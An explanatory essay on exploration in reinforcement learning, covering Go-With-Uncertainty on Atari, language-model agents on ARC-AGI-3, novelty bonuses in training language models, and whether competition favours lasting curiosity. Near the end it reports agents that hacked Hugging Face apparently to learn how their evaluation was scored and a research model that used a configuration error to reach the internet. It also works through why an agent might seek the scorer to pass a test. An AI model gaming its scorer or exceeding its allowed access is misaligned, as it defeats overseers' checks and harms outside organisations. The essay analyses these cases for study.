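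Other changes mattered less. When the groups no longer gathered at the winner's state after each set of rounds, the search did poorly, though slightly better than without the uncertainty signal. With 128 particles in total, two or four groups worked better than one or eight. The search normally redraws settings such as the number of rounds and the rollback distance at random during a run. When the experimenters drew them once and kept them for the whole run, results varied widely between runs.

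The design could be used to compare novelty and task value directly, because any measure of uncertainty can break the ties, including how much an ensemble's value estimates disagree. Mhammedi and Cohan chose random network distillation because it takes less compute than an ensemble, and they did not test an ensemble. Their results therefore show that the search needs something to direct it between rewards, but not that this has to be novelty.

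### The cost of training the policy

Mhammedi and Cohan say their search is about ten times as efficient as novelty bonuses, but this counts only the search. Each policy run learned from ten routes, so on Montezuma's Revenge it drew on ten searches, or 4 billion frames. Training the policy then took another 15 to 20 billion. The total of 19 to 24 billion frames is about ten times what the original random network distillation agent used, and about twenty times what MEME used to reach its score.

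The 2020 version of Go-Explore used about 30 billion frames by the same count, 20 billion for ten searches and 10 billion for training. Go-With-Uncertainty therefore saved experience mainly in the search. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that policy training takes far more, which makes exploration "effectively the easier part".

### Help from the experimenters

Mhammedi and Cohan describe their Atari results as free of domain-specific knowledge. Their search doesn't receive room numbers or a list of keys, but the experimenters did adapt it to each game:

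- The search treats the loss of one life as failure, although the game continues. On Pitfall!, it treats any loss of points the same way.
- Pitfall! normally ends after 20 minutes. During the search, the experimenters kept resetting the clock in the game's memory to 19:59, so the search had unlimited time. They restored the clock for policy training and the final test.
- On Venture, they processed the images differently so that the small dot representing the player would not disappear.

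Treating a lost life as failure saves time, but it can also rule out useful moves. In Pitfall!, a player who dies reappears at the left edge of the screen, and *TopoExplore* lets its search use this as a shortcut.

The method shares some of Go-Explore's weaknesses. It needs resets for both the search and the backward training. Its search runs with sticky actions, but it keeps whichever particles survive, so luck could still carry it past an obstacle that no policy could pass reliably. Because it uses random network distillation, it is also open to the noisy-television problem.

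### A policy trained on task reward alone

The final policy's reward comes only from the task, not from novelty. On Atari, Mhammedi and Cohan train it only on the game's points. In the robot-hand tasks, the experimenters gave the search an extra point for touching the object and treated losing contact as failure. They dropped both signals when training the policy, which they rewarded only for completing the task.

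Novelty seeking therefore happens only during the search inside a simulator, and the finished policy has no incentive to look for unfamiliar states. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues saw in recorded games that their policies moved efficiently, whereas agents with novelty bonuses explored dead ends and kept jumping to reach places they could touch only in mid-air. They suggested that agents with bonuses could also benefit from a final phase of training on task reward alone. Go-Explore with a learned return separates novelty seeking from the finished policy less cleanly, because its policy also earns rewards for reaching cells.

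### Loopholes in the reward

A search that ranks states by task reward can get stuck collecting points that are too easy to earn. In an appendix, Mhammedi and Cohan report a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level of Montezuma's Revenge, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the player jumps left from the rope on the right and hits the platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player earns a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can collect it and repeat this indefinitely.

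The rule for choosing winners makes this bug especially harmful, because a particle that exploits the bug always has the highest score. Its clones take over the population, and the search never leaves the level. Novelty can't correct this, because the rule uses it only to break ties in score. The experimenters had to write a detector that compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the room and checks for the sudden movement of the jump. If a reward arrives while both checks are positive, the search treats the particle as dead.

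Go-Explore had encountered a different bug in 2019. A certain sequence of moves keeps the player in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 searches that finished the first level, the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training. Mhammedi and Cohan discarded any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000.

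Some of their highest-scoring policies also wait for the first room's key to reappear, moving back and forth between that room and the next instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan allow this because the game is designed so that keys return, and some levels require it. Part of these policies' scores therefore comes from waiting near the start rather than from exploring further.

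## Language-model agents facing sparse reward

The Atari agents described so far started with no information about what keys are for. A language model, trained to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, has already learned that keys open doors, so it can identify a key as worth fetching before it has earned any reward. During 2026, such models went from almost no success on a set of unfamiliar games with sparse reward to using fewer actions than most people. It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from better exploration.

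### What prior knowledge saves

This knowledge gives a task-value explorer a better starting belief than the random prior functions that helped on chain problems. Those functions can make any unfamiliar place look valuable, whereas a language model's expectations can single out a few places as promising.

Suppose a room contains ten objects, one of which leads to a reward, and the agent can test one object per attempt. An agent with no expectations needs 5.5 attempts on average. Another agent gives one of the objects, a key, a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. It tests the key first and needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 attempts on average, if its probabilities are right. If the key is useless, it needs 6 attempts on average, only half an attempt more than the agent with no expectations. A wrong expectation therefore adds few attempts, as long as the agent drops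 it after a failed test.

Knowledge can also guide exploration in place of novelty. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) describe two examples in *Exploration with Foundation Models*. Intelligent Go-Explore uses GPT-4 to choose which earlier state to return to, whereas the original Go-Explore used hand-written rules. Motif trains an agent to play NetHack with a bonus based on what a language model judges interesting. Both methods still use a signal other than task reward, but that signal reflects human ideas of what is worth doing.

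### Montezuma's Revenge without practice

Sasso and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that accepts images, on Montezuma's Revenge and six other hard Atari games. The model had no training on the task. For each decision, it received four screens taken six time steps apart and a list of possible actions, and was asked which action to take to beat the game. The table compares its scores with those of Rainbow after different amounts of training.

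| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly named fetching the key as its goal but could not time the moves to reach it, so its score of zero is weak evidence about exploration. In Venture, it failed to recognise which small square was the player. It did better on Gravitar, where it identified its own ship and an enemy, fired, and immediately earned 250 points.

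It is unclear whether anyone has tested a 2026 model on Montezuma's Revenge. *AtariBench* covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it deliberately avoids games with sparse feedback, and Montezuma's Revenge is not among its 20 games. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, even with sticky actions off and the game paused while they chose their moves, so a newer model might still have trouble jumping past the skull in Montezuma's first room.

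Sasso and colleagues tested exploration on simpler tasks that don't require precise control. In one task, older models, including GPT-4, chose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. When prompted to maximise reward by choosing the best option, they often settled too early on a poor one. They explored better when prompted to find out which option was best. With this prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as posterior sampling when the two options' chances of success differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by only 0.2.

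In another task, the models had to find a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid. They kept returning to squares they had visited, even when prompted to use their record of past positions to find new ones. A simple count of visits to each square would have prevented this. The models' ability to predict what is likely to be valuable did not help them keep track of what they had tried.

### Games without instructions

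ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests exploration in games the player has never seen. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't matter.

The designers tried to remove the knowledge that makes Montezuma's Revenge easy for people to understand. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things such as keys, and green never means "go". Players can still use very general expectations, such as that objects persist, fall or bounce, and that some pursue goals.

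Reward is sparse because completing a level is the only success signal. The designers' standard was that random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, but they made the opening levels easier. Random play solves the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

At least two people had to solve a game completely on their first try before the designers would include it. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

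(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. In official tests, ARC Prize stops the agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

Under this rule, an action spent looking around counts the same as one spent moving towards the goal, so an agent that examines everything will score badly even if it eventually wins. Reasoning doesn't affect the score, because only actions in the game count. The agent also can't save its position and return to it, as Go-Explore did on Atari. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset takes the agent back only to the start of the current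 level and counts as an action.

### Graph search in the 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize held a contest in July and August 2025 with an early version of the benchmark. Entrants developed their agents on three public games, and the organisers tested the agents on three private ones. The table shows results for five entries, taken from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| Entry | Main method | Levels completed | Efficiency score | Actions |
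|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of screens, with learned values | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph of screens and untested actions | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |

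The ranking depends on whether the score penalizes exploratory actions. The third-place graph-search agent completed more than twice as many levels as Fluxonian, but it used about 23,000 actions per completed level, while Fluxonian used 2,400. Fluxonian's efficiency score was therefore more than twice as high.

The agent in third place is the closest of these to a pure novelty seeker. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

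1. It divides the screen into areas of a single colour and ignores what looks like a status bar.
2. It ranks the areas by how likely they are to be buttons or other objects, using their size, shape and colour.
3. It stores each distinct screen as a point in a graph, with links for the actions that lead from one screen to another.
4. It tries an untested action of high rank on the current screen. If there is none, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.
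5. It moves on to lower-ranked actions only when it can't reach any more high-ranked ones.

The agent learns nothing about the goal, and its method requires a game that always responds in the same way to the same action.

With 4,000 actions per game, the graph-based agent completed 19 of the 52 levels in the three public and three private games, while a random agent completed 9. Some of this gain came from dividing the screen into areas. A random agent that clicked on these areas, without a graph, completed at least seven public levels, compared with three for ordinary random play. As with Go-Explore's cells on Atari, performance depends heavily on what the designer treats as a distinct thing to try.

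On the private games, Fluxonian completed five levels and the random agent six. This comparison is slightly unfair to language models in general, because Fluxonian used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and Rudakov and colleagues had only one official run of Fluxonian. Their own agent did better with more time, completing a median of 30 levels in eight-hour runs with up to 96,000 actions per game. Its official result was lower because a bug made it repeat actions that reset the game.

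The winner, StochasticGoose, preferred actions that it predicted would change the screen, whether or not the result would be new. Blind Squirrel mapped screens much as the graph-search agent did, but after each success it also trained a network to estimate which actions led towards the next success. The contest therefore didn't test novelty seeking on its own. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search, and it checked later games for this problem.

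The team behind StochasticGoose has since switched to a language-model agent. Its 2026 entry, The Duck, writes code and is built on Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model. According to ARC Prize, the team attributes its gains to better base models and the ability to use images.

### How the models of 2026 explored

The best score on the benchmark's official private games at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to connect any model to the games. These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 contest, which used only three private games and preliminary human data.

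The best evidence on how the weaker models explored comes from recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings from spring 2026. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

Both models usually identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

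The models' knowledge of other games often misled them. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as if it were Breakout and wasted actions on that theory. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong explanation, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but moved on without making a plan based on it. Both dropped wrong expectations less readily than the agent in the example with ten objects, which dropped its wrong expectation after one test and lost only half an attempt.

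Completing a level could reinforce an agent's mistaken theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The assumption no longer worked in the second level, but Opus 4.7 kept it and made no further progress.

Much less is known about how Claude Opus 5 explored. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model beat five public games that no earlier model had beaten. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, which it thought made the model better at exploring and planning. The Decoder also reports that the model used equations to describe reflections in a game. ARC Prize's explanation is an interpretation of the recordings, not the result of an experiment that isolates exploration.

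ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept compact notes on object positions, the rules it had found and its planned moves, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

With a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between actions and summarises long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with this harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It took too few actions to have searched the game itself exhaustively, but it could still have searched within its reasoning, which uses no actions.

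The difference between the two harnesses also shows how much a score can depend on memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it used the same model in both conditions, so the gain did not require a new way of exploring.

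Difficulty with the images may also have lowered some of the models' scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, and people lost the efficiency advantage over models that they have in the original versions. The text versions weren't exact matches, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. The ARC-AGI-3 team disagrees that perception limits the models, citing one game on which Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. But that harness let the model process its past observations with code, so the gain could have come from better strategy, an easier way to read the screen, or both.

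ARC Prize's analyses describe how the models played but don't cover how their developers trained them, so they give no evidence on whether novelty bonuses contributed to the 2026 gains.

### When every sampled answer fails

Sparse reward also arises when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. In the simplest version, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however close.

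Group-relative methods have the model write several answers to the same problem and compare them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, the algorithm adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.)

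If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. The model learns nothing from roughly 62 of every 63 groups. Larger groups hardly help, because a group of 64 contains a correct answer 6.2% of the time, about four times as often, but takes four times as many attempts.

### Paying for unusual answers

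A novelty or diversity bonus gives the model something to learn from even when every answer is wrong. The reward becomes

r_i = c_i + β·n_i

where c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n_i measures how different the answer is from the others or from earlier ones.

Suppose a group has four answers, all wrong, with novelty scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The unusual answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. These advantages are the same for any positive value of the bonus weight β, because β scales both the differences from the group mean and the standard deviation they are divided by. Choosing a small β to limit the bonus's effect therefore doesn't weaken the push towards novelty in groups without a correct answer, which make up 98.4% of groups of 16 when the success rate is 1 in 1,000. In a version of the method that doesn't divide by the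 standard deviation, the push does shrink with β.

Rewarding unusual wrong answers is riskier than rewarding new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, where novelty often leads to points. A mathematics problem has countless different wrong answers that bring the model no closer to the right one. Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents the model from earning it with nonsense, but then the model again gets no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

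A bonus for variety among correct answers may still help if the developer can check many attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

One model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the others, so it succeeds on 50% whether it gets one attempt or 16. Another might solve each problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, so it succeeds on 30% with one attempt and 99.7% with 16. Training on correctness alone favours the first model, while a diversity bonus can favour the second. A fair test of such a bonus therefore has to measure both single-attempt and many-attempt success, with the same starting model and the same number of sampled answers.

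### Making success less rare

A developer can also make correct answers more common without any bonus, for example by using a curriculum that starts with easier problems. If practice on these raises the model's success rate on the hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the share of groups with at least one correct answer rises from 1.6% to about 81%. Whether the success rate rises that far depends on how much the easier problems have in common with the hard one.

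Hints raise the success rate directly by giving the model part of the method along with the problem. The model may learn to rely on them, so the developer has to remove them during training.

Restarting from a partial solution works like the backward training that followed Go-Explore's search. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability one half, so it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training starts after the ninth correct step, the model succeeds half the time, and almost every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. Once it has learned the last step, training can start one step earlier, where its success rate is again about one half.

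Restarts are easier with written problems than with Atari, because the developer only has to paste the first part of a solution into the prompt. But an agent on a live website may be unable to go back after it sends a message or places an order.

All these methods reward the model only for correctness, not for novelty. But the developer has to supply suitable easier problems, useful hints or a correct partial solution. If nobody has solved the problem, a correct partial solution may not exist. Go-Explore, by contrast, found its own routes before training on them.

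## Whether competition favours unbounded curiosity

A developer who wants an agent to stop exploring once it has settled its task may worry about rivals who accept no such limit. If the rivals' agents perform better, customers will choose them, and every developer will come under pressure to build systems that keep looking for something new. This argument needs four premises:

1. Seeking novelty beats other ways of exploring on some tasks with sparse reward.
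2. Those tasks resemble work that customers pay for.
3. No cheaper substitute does as well.
4. Developers adopt whatever performs best, because they don't pay for the risks.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion depends on what "curiosity" means.

### Three meanings of curiosity

A developer can use curiosity only during training. An explorer seeks novelty while it collects data, and the developer then trains a separate policy on task reward, as happened after the Go-Explore searches.

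Curiosity can also be return-controlled, which means the agent keeps its novelty bonus but the task reward it earns sets the weight of that bonus, as in Agent57.

Or it can be lasting, which means that the released system goes on seeking unfamiliar things whether or not they matter to its task.

The worry holds only if competition favours lasting curiosity. With training-only curiosity, a developer gets the explorer's discoveries and can still release a system that has no incentive to seek novelty. Return-controlled curiosity is less clear, but the developer of an agent like Agent57 could release only the policy that gets no novelty bonus.

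### Sparse reward in paid work

The evidence for the first premise is good only when novelty seeking is compared with dithering, because the experiments on the hard Atari games did not compare a strong novelty seeker with a strong task-value explorer that used the same learner.

Much paid work has sparse reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models, gives two reasons why reasoning tasks are hard to explore: usually only the final answer earns a reward, and one early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, it completes 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time, but 100 steps only 0.6% of the time.

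Sparse reward alone doesn't make novelty useful, though, because a program can fail in countless new ways without getting any closer to working.

Looking for unknown flaws in software is a better match. When OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, the exercise turned up a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But an assignment like this already gives an agent a reason to examine unfamiliar code, so the agent may not need a novelty bonus.

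### What developers use instead

According to the survey, language models explore in training mainly because they pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The developer controls how random the choice is with a temperature, τ. If the model gives token v a score z_v, it picks that token with probability

p(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ)

where the sum is over all tokens u. With two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the model picks the better one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. This is close to dithering, except that the model's training has already made sensible choices likely.

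Many developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread over several tokens. This bonus doesn't depend on what the model has tried before, so it is not a novelty bonus. The survey cites strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

Developers can make reward more frequent with curricula, restarts from partial solutions, and teacher models that score a student's attempts in detail. The survey found no study that compares the novelty bonuses for language models on a shared benchmark, so it is still unclear whether any of them is worth the extra resources it needs.

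Some developers have described their own practice:

- Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a way for models to extend their training data by "learning to explore with rewards".
- *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a later model, also expects agents to improve through their own exploration. The blogger aakashkumarnain, in *Kimi K2*, a summary of that report, says that Moonshot kept the temperature high while the model explored and also used a schedule that lowered it.
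- On its website, Kimi credits pretraining, the first stage of training on text, with making exploration "tractable, efficient, and generalizable".
- Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an additional stage of training on varied data, before reinforcement learning, to give the model plenty of room to explore. Xiaomi then spent more compute on larger batches, more varied environments and more careful grading. A novelty bonus is not on this list.

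It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses novelty bonuses to train its largest models. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the changes to isolation, permissions and monitoring that OpenAI announced for its research environments in August 2026. These changes limit what a model can reach, but they are not evidence of how it explores.

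### An explorer that stays in training

The best evidence that novelty can add something to these substitutes comes from Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They trained small language models on mathematics problems in three stages:

1. An explorer, which starts as a copy of the model, trains with a bonus from random network distillation. Only correct answers earn the bonus.
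2. A filter removes solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive. It keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A student, which starts as another copy of the same model, learns to imitate these solutions. It then trains on correctness alone.

The explorer used 200 steps of reinforcement learning and the student 100. The student was more accurate on average than a model trained for the same total of 300 steps with DAPO, a standard method that already encourages some variety. It also did better than a DAPO model trained for 1,200 steps, so longer training alone does not explain the gain.

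By contrast, adding the bonus directly to DAPO's reward lowered accuracy on mathematics below plain DAPO's, and lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions below the original model's. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for correct mathematics does not measure whether the model is forgetting other things.

This result both supports and weakens the argument about competition. It suggests that novelty can find solutions that the usual substitutes miss, but also that a developer gets more from novelty by keeping it out of the released model. The models had only about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the losses on general tests were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum suspect the losses would grow in larger training runs, but did not test this.

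Two other recent methods also give a novelty bonus only for correct answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct reasoning that is improbable under a frozen earlier copy of the model. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a correct answer for differing from earlier answers to the same problem. If no answer in a group is correct, *ExTra* has the model generate new answers from the opening part of an existing answer. So on the hardest problems, where reward is rarest, the method relies on a different starting point rather than on its novelty bonus.

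The student may still inherit other traits from the explorer, even though the two are trained separately. The filter checks answers, length and repetition, so it would not catch an unwanted habit that also appears in correct solutions. By the fourth round of a longer version, the students' solutions were nearly as varied in meaning as the explorers'. But a model can have several ways to solve a problem without seeking novelty for its own sake.

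### Learning after release

The best argument for lasting curiosity is that an agent can't practise some work beforehand. An agent that meets unfamiliar office software or laboratory equipment has to explore on the job, so its developer can't confine exploration to an earlier stage. On Montezuma's Revenge, the Never Give Up policy with the largest bonus weight outscored the policy without a bonus even after training. Punjwani and Goldblum also expect exploration to matter more as models master familiar strategies, because the problems left to train on will be those where correct solutions are rare.

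An agent's task can give it reason to explore while it works. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without examining everything in them, although its training may have included novelty bonuses.

Lasting curiosity also costs customers money, because they pay for the computation an agent wastes on irrelevant novelty, such as a noisy television. Xiaomi designed its grading partly to make solutions shorter. A rival whose agent stops when the job is done could charge less.

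Lasting curiosity would therefore give a commercial advantage only in a job that the agent can't practise in advance, where the task gives too little guidance and unfamiliar things lead to reward often enough to make up for the time wasted on those that don't. Some scientific research may fit this description, but none of the experiments shows a commercial system gaining from curiosity that it keeps after release.

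### Exploring enough to meet every trap

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that, unlike Atari agents, may not be able to start again after a fatal mistake. They proved that an agent with a strong enough guarantee of learning to act well will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

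The guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality, compares what the agent's policy can expect to earn from its current position with what the best possible policy could earn from there. The gap must shrink to zero over time, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could simulate. An agent stuck in a trap satisfies the guarantee if it earns as much as it can there, even if it could have earned more by avoiding the trap.

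The proof begins with an action sequence that the agent has tried n times without success. Another possible environment matches the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. Since the guarantee covers that environment too, the agent can't stop at n tries. This holds for every n, so the agent must try the sequence infinitely often if it keeps getting opportunities.

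If each try has at least some fixed probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most

(1 − ε)^n

which falls to zero. With ε = 0.01, the agent survives 500 tries less than 1% of the time.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must have the guarantee for all computable environments, including those that contain irreversible mistakes and never restart.
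- In the real environment, no course of action can bring the agent close to the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
- The agent must keep getting recognisable opportunities to enter the trap, with a probability of harm that stays above some fixed level. If the opportunities stop, the theorem counts the agent as incapacitated instead.
- The agent has unlimited time. The theorem does not say how soon the harm comes.

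The theorem is a reason not to require that an agent eventually learn everything that could matter. It does not predict what commercial systems will do, because no Atari agent or language model has this guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for posterior sampling, which aims at task reward rather than novelty. Posterior sampling has a weaker form of the guarantee, in which the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. It can stop exploring when it has only two doors to consider, but when it must consider every computable environment, there is always some remaining hypothesis under which another try would be worthwhile.

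An agent that weighs the value of information exactly can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. The agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the reward will ever come falls to at most 1 in 103. Another try would then lower the expected return to about 0.46 at most, so the agent should keep taking the safe action.

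An agent that stops exploring gives up the guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality, since it may miss a reward that comes later. The conclusion of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent with this guarantee, as one that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". A developer who pays for equipment damaged by exploration has a commercial reason to prefer the agent that stops.

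Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor choose the action whenever it explores, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Over time, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less, provided that it doesn't look too far ahead.

### When the task is the reason to explore

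Exploring only for task reward can still be harmful, because the most valuable information may be how to get the reward without doing the task. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for a passing score and has a 20% chance of passing honestly, so its expected reward is 2. If knowing how the scorer works would let it pass every time, that knowledge is worth 8. A task-value explorer would look for it even without any interest in novelty.

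METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), judged that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored. This fits seeking information for a task better than curiosity about anything unfamiliar.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour but not the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for independent investigations into whether specific training runs reinforce such misbehaviour. Without these investigations, outsiders can't tell how much a model's training, including any bonus for exploration, contributes to the misbehaviour.

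A developer can reduce this risk by blocking the agent's access to the scorer and penalising unauthorised actions. Removing a novelty bonus would not be enough, because the agent would still have a reason to look for the scorer.

### Who paid for the pauses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, because of the July incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

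In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the pause lasted 11 days. The incident shows that keeping exploration inside training protects outsiders only if the training environment is secure.

OpenAI therefore bore some of the burden, in delays, engineering work and computation, but so did others. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Those organisations had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the agents.

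These pauses contradict the premise that developers pay nothing for risk, but the argument needs only a weaker claim, that they do not pay for all of it. Let g be a developer's gain from a risky method, p the probability of a serious incident, c the developer's own cost and h the harm to everyone else. The developer comes out ahead if

g > p·c

but the gain exceeds the total expected harm only if

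g > p·(c + h).

With g = 3, p = 0.1, c = 20 and h = 30, the developer expects to lose 2 and gain 3, so it adopts the method. The total expected loss is 5.

Competition affects c in two ways. A developer loses more from a pause while rivals keep training, so it has more reason to avoid incidents and, once one has happened, more reason to keep the pause short. If developers had to compensate outsiders in full, c would rise to 50 in the example, and the method would no longer be worth adopting.
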